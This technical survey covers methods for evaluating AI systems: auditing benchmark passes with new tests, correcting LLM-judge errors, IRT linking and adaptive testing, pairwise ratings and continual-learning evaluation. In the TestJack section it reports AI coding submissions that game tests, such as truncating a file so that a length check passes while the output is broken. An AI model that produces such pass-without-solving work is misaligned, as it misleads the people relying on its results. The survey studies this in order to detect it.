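On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks, the share of tasks solved rose from 22.3% to 37.0%. A different search method that could see the real benchmark scores reached 42.6%. A version with a fixed checker reached 35.4%, and results varied by almost 2 points between runs, so revising the checker contributed little. The task wording and the rules for accepting changes stayed fixed, and these may have done more than the revised checks to keep the standard steady.

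### Tests written after the answer

Executable tests can also be updated without relying entirely on a model's judgment of what is correct. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines programming submissions that had passed a benchmark's own tests. For each submission, a model compares the code with the task description to find requirements the code may not meet, then writes new tests for them. A new test counts only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it. If the submission fails the test, a second model checks whether the task description requires the tested behaviour.

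One submission passed a test of a compressed file's length by cutting off the end of the file, which made the file unreadable. The original tests did not open the file. A test that opens it fails this submission and passes the reference solution, and anyone can rerun it.

Across five benchmarks, TestJack rejected 34.4% of the submissions that had passed (1,545 of 4,487). The table shows the share of all attempts counted as successful before and after the audit.

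| Benchmark | Original tests | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| All five benchmarks | 50.6% | 33.2% |

About 70% of the attempts came from DeepSWE, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark. The result is still striking because DeepSWE's makers wrote its tests by hand to avoid the gaps in earlier tests.

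Seeing the submissions helped TestJack find many more of the faulty ones. On three of the benchmarks, a rival method that strengthens the tests in advance found only 9.9% of the faulty submissions that TestJack found. Some failures depend on how a program is written, so test writers can't anticipate them all.

The audit can overturn an undeserved pass but not an undeserved failure. OpenAI found that many tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct solutions, so the true success rates could be higher than the corrected ones.

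Writing separate tests for each submission makes comparisons less fair. Two submissions can have the same fault, and the auditing model, GPT-5.5, may find it in only one. GPT-5.5 was also one of the systems under test. The reference solution prevents it from inventing a wrong test, but it could still search some systems' code more thoroughly than others'.

A cheaper version of TestJack avoids part of this problem by examining a few submissions for each task and running the resulting tests on the rest. It found 72.4% of the faulty submissions at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only about half of its rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague task descriptions, because a shared test may require something the description only implies. The cheaper version is useful for deciding which submissions to examine, but its results shouldn't replace the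 scores.

When a benchmark is meant to rank systems, it makes sense to collect the new tests from all the submissions, have someone check them against the task descriptions, and run the approved tests on every system. The tests can keep improving between rounds, as long as all systems in a round take the same ones.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Tasks such as judging whether a reply is safe have no reference solution to run, so evaluators still need human labels each time the judge or the systems change. They can get more out of a small number of labels by setting bounds on how inaccurate the judge could plausibly be. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate a system's failure rate together with how often the judge catches a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm.

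The method uses the human labels to set a range for each of the judge's error rates. If people found 20 failures and the judge caught 18 of them, the range for its catch rate is about 78% to 94%. The method then finds the failure rate that best fits all the human and judge verdicts, using only error rates within those ranges. This prevents a few unlucky labels from producing implausible error rates for the judge.

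On two datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this correction reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other corrections. A version that groups the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, those reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels.

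The factor-two limit doesn't strictly apply here, because the method accepts a small bias in return for less noise. If the ranges are wrong, part of that bias can remain no matter how many answers the judge grades. Shen and colleagues show that when the error rates are fixed at slightly wrong values, the method does better than the unrestricted estimate on small samples but worse once the sample is large enough.

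The judge's errors may also differ between groups of answers. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a judge's confidence to better match how often it is right within each group, such as answers from its own model family. This reduced the errors both for groups specified in advance and for other groups, and improved the judge's predictions of human preferences. The adjustment reflects only the answers used to fit it, so a new family of systems needs new human verdicts on its answers.

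## How can systems be compared when they took different tests?

When a test adapts to each system, the raw scores may not show which system is better. Suppose a test maker searches for questions that system A answers correctly half the time, then does the same for system B. Each system scores about 50% on its own test, even if A's questions are school arithmetic and B's are research problems. The difference between the systems is in how hard their questions are, so the test maker has to measure that difficulty on a common scale to compare them.

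Refreshed tests have a milder version of this problem, because a January round and a July round may not be equally hard. Linking deals with both cases by using an anchor to put scores from different tests on one scale. The anchor is either an item that appears in both tests or a system that takes both.

### Linking two tests

The simplest common scale comes from the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each system an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $\beta$, and only the difference between them matters:

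$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta-\beta$$

A system has a 50% chance of passing an item whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance if the item is one unit easier. The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of passing, measured in logits. If two systems attempt the same item, $\beta$ cancels when we subtract one system's log-odds from the other's, so the difference should be the same for every item.

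The model also estimates difficulty more sensibly than a simple failure rate does. Sun and colleagues point out that an item's difficulty should depend on both how many models failed it and how capable those models are.

Suppose system A took test 1, system B took test 2, and an older system, the anchor, took both. Suppose also that all items within a test are equally hard, which keeps the arithmetic short.

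| System | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (log-odds 0.847) | not tested |
| B | not tested | 60% (log-odds 0.405) |
| Anchor | 50% (log-odds 0) | 30% (log-odds −0.847) |

A is 0.85 logits above the anchor and B is 1.25 above it, so B is ahead by about 0.41, although its raw score is 10 points lower. The model also predicts how each system would score on the test it didn't take, with A getting 50% on test 2 and B getting about 78% on test 1.

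Linking adds noise because the anchor's two scores each have sampling error. With 500 items in each test, B's lead has a standard error of about 0.19 logits, compared with 0.13 if A and B had received these scores on the same test. The 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.04 to 0.77. With rounds of 50 items, the standard error would be about 0.6, too large to show which system is better.

A contaminated anchor does more damage than noise. Suppose the anchor's training data included some of test 1, which raised its score there from 30% to 50%. Without the leak, A would be $0.847 + 0.847 = 1.69$ logits above the anchor and B would still be 1.25 above it, making A the better system by 0.44 logits. The leak in the anchor reversed the ranking of A and B, though neither of them had changed.

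Treating the items as equally hard can also mislead. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −2 and half have a difficulty of 2. A system with ability 0 scores 50% and one with ability 1 scores about 61%. If all the items were equally hard, those scores would imply a gap of 0.45 logits, but the real gap is 1. Test makers therefore estimate a difficulty for every item.

Guessing causes a similar error. If the tests in the table had four answer options, the anchor's 30% would be barely above the 25% that guessing earns. After a correction for guessing, B's lead grows from 0.41 logits to about 1.4. A richer formula, the three-parameter model, handles this by giving each item a guessing rate $c$ and a slope $a$, which shows how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones:

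$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The extra parameters take more data to estimate, and the gap in log-odds between two systems is no longer the same on every item.

### A scale that grows when a system leaves its range

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the Rasch model to compare systems that each get different questions. Its method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, has a separate scale for each of four abilities: refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following detailed instructions and resisting pressure to agree with a mistake. For instruction following, ordinary software checks every answer, so no AI judge can distort the results.

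To build that scale, the researchers collected 823 writing tasks and 83 kinds of constraint, such as including certain keywords or staying between 80 and 120 words. They randomly combined tasks with up to three constraints to make 500 candidate items. Nine open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, then attempted the items up to 40 times each. The 183 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time became anchors, because an item that every model nearly always passes or fails provides little information about any of them.

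The researchers then found the abilities and difficulties that best explained all the pass counts, setting zero at the nine models' average ability. The models' abilities ranged from −1.25 to 0.96. The anchors' difficulties stay fixed from then on.

A new model starts with five anchors of varied difficulty, which give a rough estimate of its ability. The program then repeatedly picks the most informative anchor. The information from an attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's probability of passing. This product is 0.25 for an anchor the model passes half the time and 0.09 for one it passes 90% of the time, so the best choice is the anchor whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. The test stops when three updates in a row change the estimate by less than 0.02 logits, or after about 50 anchors.

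If the new model's ability is outside the range of the nine reference models, few anchors match it, so the program searches for better items. In each round it picks a task, decides how many constraints to add and which ones, and measures how often the new model passes. The reward is highest when the model passes the software's check in half of its attempts, whereas the reward for R-Zero's challenger is highest when half of the answers agree. The program returns more often to tasks and constraints that have earned high rewards, and it tends to add more constraints after an easy item and fewer after a hard one. The search aims to find 50 items.

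At this point the new model passes about half of the new items, which shows only that its ability is close to their difficulty. Both values are still unknown, so the nine reference models attempt the new items too, which takes up to 18,000 more responses. Because the reference models' abilities are already known, their pass rates determine the difficulty of each new item on the old scale. The program can then estimate the new model's ability from the old and new items together.

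### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested the search by running it on each of the nine reference models. If the search works, stronger models should get harder items. In instruction following, the correlation between a model's ability and the average difficulty of its items was 0.967, and 0.883 when the researchers left out each model's answers to its own items. The Rasch model predicted pass rates on single items less well. Its typical error for each reference model was between 16 and 29 percentage points, while chance alone would produce about 8.

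The researchers then tested five new models from families not in the reference panel. The table compares the short adaptive test with an estimate from all 183 anchors.

| Model | Short test | All anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| granite-4.1-8b | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| phi-4 | −0.88 | −0.83 |

The short test identified the best and worst models but ranked Phi-4-reasoning-plus above granite, while the full set of anchors ranked it below. The full result is also doubtful for this pair, because a length limit cut off 48.5% of the answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, and those answers passed much less often than the complete ones. The researchers estimate that the cutoffs could have lowered its pass rate by as much as 22 points.

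Only Falcon was outside the reference range. With the new items added, its estimate rose from 1.38 to 1.76 using all the anchors, and to 1.99 using only those from the short test. These two estimates differ by 0.23, far more than the reported standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.04 can explain. The standard errors leave out the uncertainty in the item difficulties, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

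Extending the scale gets harder as new models move further from the old ones. Suppose a new model is 4 logits above the best reference model. If the new model passes an item half the time, the best reference model has a 1.8% chance of passing it, which is less than one expected pass in 40 attempts. When all nine reference models almost always fail an item, their results show that it is hard but can't measure how hard. Today's leading models would probably need a stronger reference panel, including some models that can handle both old and new items.

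### Shorter tests and growing item banks

Adaptive testing also lets existing benchmarks be run with far fewer items. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe ATLAS, which uses the three-parameter model, in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. They calibrated the items of five benchmarks on results from a public leaderboard with more than 3,000 models. ATLAS picks each next item at random from the five most informative ones to avoid relying too heavily on a few types of item. It gives each model at least 30 items, then stops once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough or the model has answered 500.

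On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, ATLAS needed an average of 41 items instead of the full bank of 5,600. Its estimates of model ability differed from those of the full bank by an average of 0.157, on a scale from about −3 for near-random models to 3 for very capable ones. This is accurate enough to rank a large group of models but may not distinguish two of similar ability.

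ATLAS also uses linking during calibration. Fitting thousands of items at once takes too much computation, so Li and colleagues fitted them in separate groups. Every model had answered every item, so the researchers could use the models as anchors to align the groups' scales.

A test maker can add new items later with fixed-parameter calibration, which estimates the new items' difficulties while keeping the old ones fixed. Suppose an old item has a difficulty of 1.0 and a system passes such items half the time, so its ability is also 1.0. If it passes a new item 30% of the time, the new item's difficulty is about 1.85. Published abilities don't have to change, as they might if all the items were refitted together. According to Wang and colleagues, Habba and colleagues (2026) use this approach with several abilities per model, so that new datasets and models can be added without a full recalibration.

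Holding old values fixed also preserves their errors. When each round is linked only to the one before, errors accumulate over a long series. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, a comparison across nine links has a standard error of 0.3. A test maker can limit this by keeping some secret items from the first round, or by running the same old models on every round. Open models are especially useful for this because nobody can withdraw a saved copy.

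### Does one ability fit all the items?

A single scale is appropriate only if a system that is better on one item is better on all of them, which is clearly not the case across broad skills. In Wang and colleagues' study, a different reference model came first in each of the four categories. Gemma 3 12B was the best at answering harmless requests that look suspicious, but the second worst at resisting pressure to agree with a mistake. The researchers therefore kept four separate scales.

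Even a narrow category can involve several abilities. Wang and colleagues compared the Rasch model with more complex formulas by hiding 10% of the results and predicting them. The complex formulas fitted the visible results better, but the Rasch model made the best predictions in three of the four categories. However, the study had only nine reference models, which gave it little data for estimating the complex formulas. Zheng and Yang had results from thousands of models, and their best predictions used between 8 and 128 dimensions, depending on the benchmark. Those dimensions are a statistical tool and may not correspond to separate skills, but they make it unlikely that one number captures everything.

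This matters for linking because an anchor can be unusually good at the subject of one test. If the anchor in the first example was a programming specialist and test 1 had more programming, its score of 50% on that test would make the test look easier than it is for other systems. The same would happen if questions from test 1 had leaked into the anchor's training data.

Items can also favour a family of related models. When Zheng and Yang scored models only on the least biased items, many close pairs from different families changed places in four of the five benchmarks. Changing the items explains some of this, since close pairs within the same family also changed places about 10 percentage points more often than with random subsets. For pairs from different families, the increase was 7 to 18 points larger still, so family bias seems to be real.

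Zheng and Yang chose items for scoring rather than linking, but their result suggests a check on anchors. If a set of anchor items overestimates one family's ability by 0.2 logits on average, every later estimate for that family will also be 0.2 logits too high. Adding more anchors of the same kind won't correct this. A test maker can check for this bias by estimating abilities separately from two halves of the anchors and comparing the results for each family.

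### Do difficulties stay the same?

Linking also depends on anchor items being as hard for the next group of systems as they were for the last. Wang and colleagues tested a mild version of this by removing one reference model at a time and recalculating everything. In instruction following, the order of the items hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.988). The removed model's ability never moved by more than 0.045 logits.

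The item difficulties were less stable. They changed by a median of 0.123 logits, compared with 0.034 in simulations where the data fit the Rasch model exactly. The largest changes across the four categories were more than 10 logits. An item's difficulty can probably change that much when only the removed model had mixed results on it, because no finite difficulty fits an item that all the other models always pass or always fail. These errors seem to have largely cancelled out over 183 anchors, but they might not over five.

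Querying the same models more often doesn't solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that repeated queries reduce the noise in one model's results but don't add test-takers. Nine models with 40 attempts each are still only nine test-takers, and several in this panel are closely related.

Some studies have found item estimates to be more stable. *RIDE* (2025) calibrated 2,000 mathematics items on 35 models. Adding up to five more models barely changed the items' order of difficulty, but a large change was unlikely because most of the data stayed the same. Li and colleagues ran a harder test, leaving out whole model families and trying newer models. They report that the item parameters transferred reasonably well.

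Translation can change an item's difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that a third to a half of the items became significantly easier or harder when translated, even after adjusting for how hard each language was overall. The slopes were even less stable. An English item and its translation therefore can't serve as the same anchor unless someone first checks that they are equally hard.

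The test conditions have to stay the same too. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards and found that the estimated abilities shifted systematically between them. One leaderboard supplied the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's answer was right. If an anchor system takes the two tests under different conditions, part of the measured difference between the tests comes from the conditions.

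### Are the anchors clean?

Using several anchor systems makes a leak easier to find. In the contamination example, the leaky anchor made test 2 look 0.85 logits harder than test 1, although the two were equally hard. If two clean systems had also taken both tests, each would have scored about the same on both. The median of the three estimates of the difficulty gap would be close to zero, and the leaky anchor would stand out. This method fails if most of the anchors saw the same leaked items, which is quite possible when they all trained on the same public web pages.

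Incorrect answer keys offer another way to check for leaks. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) studied the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. For each item, they tested whether stronger models agreed with the key more often or less often than weaker ones. If they agreed less often, the key is probably wrong. GPT-5.4, which weighed the verdicts of several strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled.

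Most models disagreed with these wrong keys, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model trained to score answers by how much people would prefer them, agreed with them 78% of the time. Similar models agreed 38% of the time. Land and Bikel can't tell whether the model had seen the items in training or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. Either is a good reason for a test maker to choose another system as an anchor.

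Leaked anchor items cause a different error, making a whole new generation of systems look better than it is. If this year's systems were trained on the anchors, those items are easier for them than for last year's systems. Anchor items therefore have to stay secret as long as the scale is in use. When systems write the tests, no system should serve as an anchor on its own items, because self-bias could raise its score.

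### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Pairwise ratings avoid item difficulties altogether. Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. Each AI model $i$ has a score $s_i$, and

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j$$

This is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of an item. It allows comparisons between models that have never been matched against each other. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that a simple average of win rates would be unfair because some models face stronger opponents than others. Suppose A beats X 70% of the time, B beats Y 60% of the time, and Y beats X 70% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the linking example, and B is again 0.41 ahead, or about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

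This method works for open-ended tasks with no answer key, and people can keep asking new questions. But the scores depend on what users ask and on which models they compare. Suppose three models rank differently on three kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

If the three kinds are equally common and voters always choose the better model, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a cycle, so it gives all three the same score and predicts that every match is even. If programming prompts rise to 60% of the total and the others fall to 20% each, A beats both rivals and comes first. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) notes that cycles arise naturally when several skills or strategies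 matter, and proposes a model that allows for them.

Another problem is that the Bradley–Terry model requires odds to multiply. If the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, the odds that A beats C must be 4 to 1. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), this kind of rule fails when two models are very alike, because people tell them apart more decisively than their scores would predict.

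For example, suppose the new version of a model gives almost the same answers as the old one but with fewer mistakes. Against other models, the old version wins 50% of the time and the new one 52%. Scores based on these results imply that the new version should win about 52% of direct matches against the old one. But it might win 60%, because voters see almost the same answer twice, once with a mistake and once without. No pair of scores fits both results, so the measured gap depends on how often the two versions are matched against each other.

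AI judges can also produce cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found these cycles to be common, especially with weaker judges. If each model is compared only with a single baseline model, the cycles stay hidden and the choice of baseline can affect the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) instead compared every pair among 20 models. With both rankings corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers, the resulting ranking had a 96.4% correlation with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval, which uses a single baseline. Without the correction, the correlations were 85.4% and 81.4%, so correcting for length helped much more than comparing every pair.

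### Joining many benchmarks through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index links whole benchmarks, using the models that have taken several of them as anchors. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and predict the score as

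$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the tasks are about equally hard, because a small improvement in a model then raises the score a lot.

The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because those provide little overlap. As with the Rasch model, the data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so the researchers set both by using WinoGrande as the reference benchmark. The published index uses a different scale, which according to *Frontier Lag* (2026) sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

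Joining benchmarks in this way allows comparisons between models released years apart. An early model scores near zero on today's hardest mathematics tests, and a new one gets almost everything right on WinoGrande, but the models released in between connect the two. The capability estimates also agree fairly well with a separate measure, the length of task that models can complete. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

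The index has the same problem at its upper end as the reference panel of small models. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, the scores show that it is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

The assumption of one ability also causes errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that the two developers concentrate on different skills. Because the formula assumes one ability, a model's place on the index can also depend on which benchmarks it has taken. A programming specialist with scores only from programming tests would seem more capable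 than if it had taken all the tests.

This problem is smaller when models share more benchmarks. *Messier* (2026), which covers a collection of results for AI agents, warns that ability estimates are comparable only when models have enough benchmarks in common, and that models with few results shouldn't be included in an overall ranking. Enough overlap is hard to get from scores that developers choose to publish. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected such scores for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks, and only about 10% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had a score.

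Lin and Lin found that adding more benchmarks still helped. Using the same models, they fitted one scale to ten selected benchmarks and another to all the suitable ones, then used each to predict rankings on held-out benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.804 with the ten benchmarks and 0.839 with the larger set. But a large collection can count the same skill several times, and a developer could exploit this by publishing results on many similar tests that suit its model.

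Their remedy is to give less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions. When they added copies of existing benchmarks, models moved by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 places with the new weights. The new weights could do worse than equal weights when models had reported different benchmarks, because a model with a score on only one of five similar tests got too little credit for that skill. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it had reported, fixed this problem in their experiments. The weights made almost no difference to the predictions, so their main benefit is making the ranking harder to distort with repeated tests.

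## How is a system tested while it keeps learning?

Linking assumes that an anchor system has the same ability in both tests. That assumption isn't safe for a continual learning system, whose behaviour changes with experience after release.

A single score is useful only if a system behaves the same way over time and for every user. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish frozen systems, which meet this condition, from three levels of continual learning.

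| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – |
| Within a session | The conversation so far, which the model reads before each answer | Until the session ends |
| Stored memory | Notes, files or procedures kept outside the model | Across sessions |
| Changed weights | The model's own parameters | Across sessions |

One product can combine several levels. Stored memory and changed weights can be separate for each user or shared by all users. If they are separate, a product with a million users may soon have a million different versions.

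Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, learns by updating weights that all its users share. According to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), the tool's developer needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. If a benchmark took a day to run, its results would apply to a version that users no longer had.

Systems can also get worse without anyone attacking them. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that learns from empathetic conversations and becomes less able to reason about patient privacy.

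### Systems that change their own inputs

In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft deployed a system that matched drivers with riders and kept learning from the results. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which affects the matches available later. Behdin and colleagues describe a similar effect in recommendation systems, where repeated suggestions change what users like.

Recorded data is less useful for testing when a system's decisions affect the data that follows. A day's data recorded under one system for matching drivers with riders can't fully test a second system, which would have left the drivers in different places. Lyft instead used switchback experiments, alternating between two systems in live use.

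A language model can affect its later inputs in two ways. A user may ask a different follow-up question because of the model's last answer, or the model, acting as an agent, may choose which file to open next. Two identical copies given the same request can therefore soon be working on different tasks.

### Score first, then learn

Researchers who study data streams, in which new cases keep arriving, can evaluate a changing system by scoring its answer to each new case before letting it learn from that case. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, call this test-then-train or prequential evaluation and describe it as the most common strategy in practice. Because each case is new to the system when it is scored, the evaluator doesn't need a separate test set.

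Evaluators can also do this in blocks, as *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) does. Suppose systems X and Y each go through nine blocks of 100 items.

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 60% |

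Both systems average 60%, but X leads by 20 points in the first block and Y leads by 20 in the last. X is the better choice for a job that ends after three blocks. If Y keeps what it has learned, it is the better choice for a job that starts where the test ended.

The average also reacts slowly when a system gets worse. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) warns that thousands of old correct answers can hide several recent mistakes. One remedy is to average only the most recent blocks. Over the last three, Y scores 75%. Another is to give older blocks less weight. If $s_i$ is the score in block $i$ and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1, the faded score after block $t$ is

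$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha^{\,t-i} s_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha^{\,t-i}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, each block counts half as much as the one after it, and Y's faded score is also about 75%. The score is noisier because fewer items count. A single block of 100 items has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to show Y's rise from 40% to 80% but too large to confirm any single 5-point step.

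A rising curve doesn't prove that a system has learned, because the later blocks may have been easier. If X is frozen, its steady 60% suggests that the blocks were about equally hard, though they may not have been equally hard for Y. The best comparison is therefore between Y and a copy of Y that is prevented from learning.

### Separating learning from starting ability

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six sequences of related items, in which early items contain information that helps with later ones. In one sequence, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries per question. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. A system that remembers these details needs fewer queries and scores higher. After question 20, the database changes,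 and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

Every system also answers each item without any memory of the others. The gain is the difference between the two scores, and Asawa and colleagues divide it by the largest gain the system could have made. If $\bar r_{\text{mem}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{none}}$ are its average scores with and without memory and $r_{\max}$ is the best possible score, the normalized gain is

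$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{mem}} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{none}}}$$

A system that scores 50% with memory and 30% without it has a normalized gain of $20/70$, or about 29%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with the full record of earlier items in its context. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it maintained itself. But its score with the notepad was barely better than that of GPT-5.4 with no memory, so a system can learn a lot and still not be a good choice.

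The paper concludes that keeping the full record works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true of some of them, but with GPT-5.4 the memory system Mem0 gained 20.2% and the full record 20.1%. On the current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 leads by 22.4% to 18.9%. The differences are also less certain than they look, because Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it. For single sequences, the leaderboard lists the same margin of error for the gain as for the score, which suggests that the margins leave out chance error in the baseline.

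*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, measures learning within a single long task. It has 134 tasks, such as reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal or writing a computer-checked proof, and agents work on each for at least 12 hours. They can submit work for feedback whenever they like. The evaluation software also scores their work at regular intervals without showing them the scores.

A score could rise over 12 hours simply because the system gets more attempts. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same total time on 17 tasks in two ways. One continuous 12-hour run averaged 43.0, while the best of six separate 2-hour runs averaged 36.1. This is good evidence that continuity helps, but learning may not explain the whole difference, because the continuous run also kept its files and the agent didn't have to rebuild unfinished work.

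EdgeBench separates learning from starting ability by choosing 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts were about equally good, then measuring how much each model improves in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025.

EdgeBench records the best score so far, which can never fall, so it can't reveal forgetting. A better first attempt doesn't guarantee a better final result. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 two, four or six research tasks before a weather forecasting task. The model's first attempt at forecasting was 3.6 to 5.5 points better than without the earlier tasks, but its final result was up to 1.8 points worse. There was only one run for each number of earlier tasks, so this is weak evidence.

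### When the tools change instead

A system's surroundings can change even if the system doesn't learn. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 802 tasks in 17 sequences of three to six stages. Each stage adds new tools, written procedures or specialist agents that the main agent can call on. The old tasks stay the same, and everything needed to solve them remains available.

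In the first part of the study, a fresh agent with no memory attempts both old and new tasks at every stage. If it gets worse at an old task, the likely cause, other than chance, is the larger choice of tools. Ke and colleagues call this harness-induced forgetting. In their summary, the largest relative drop is 5.3% for tools, 4.0% for procedures and 34.7% for specialist agents, although an opening chart shows 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%. The drop for specialist agents is by far the largest in both cases, but the agent passed only about three of the 63 tasks in the set where the 34.7% drop occurred, so the drop may come from very few tasks.

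In the second part, agents learn from some tasks at each stage and are tested on others. With growing sets of tools, the best memory method raised the pass rate on a set of office tasks from 30.2% to 38.6%. On a harder set of tasks, it scored 10.1%, compared with 12.2% without learning, a difference of about one task. Two other methods improved on old tasks but did worse on newly added ones in the harder set, a trade-off that an overall average could hide.

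### Order, history and forgetting

A comparison of two systems can be unfair if they learn the same tasks in different orders. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, tested four learning methods that predict how road users will move. Each method learned four road layouts in all 24 possible orders, three times per order. The order explained 65% to 91% of the variation in two common measures: error on the current task and the change in error on earlier tasks. Nearly all of this effect came from which layout was first, because the models couldn't learn the smallest dataset without earlier training.

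The methods ranked in exactly opposite ways in two orders that differed only in the last two layouts. Li and colleagues traced the reversal to chance variation on the first layout, which was the same in both orders. With only one run per order, researchers could easily have mistaken the reversal for strong evidence that order decides which method performs best.

Task order also affects the scores of language models with memory. In *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when related tasks came together and 39.6 when they were shuffled. A common precaution is to repeat the test with the cases in several random orders, which *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) calls controlled permutations. But shuffling everything would remove the change that the test is meant to study. Continual Learning Bench avoids this by shuffling the questions from before the database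 change separately from those after it.

Deployed systems also have different histories. Suppose one company's copy of system A scores 75% on a common test and another company's copy of system B scores 70%. A may be better, or it may have had more useful experience. If the evaluator has records of both histories, each system can learn from both:

| | After the first company's history | After the second company's history |
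|---|---|---|
| System A | 75% | 62% |
| System B | 80% | 70% |

B is better than A after either history, although A's deployed copy scored higher. This comparison works best when the systems' own actions had little effect on the recorded inputs.

To measure forgetting, an evaluator has to repeat earlier tasks. The usual measure, backward transfer, is the average change since the system first learned each task. If $a_{k,i}$ is the score on task $i$ after learning $k$ tasks, and there are $N$ tasks in all, it is

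$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\left(a_{N,i} - a_{i,i}\right)$$

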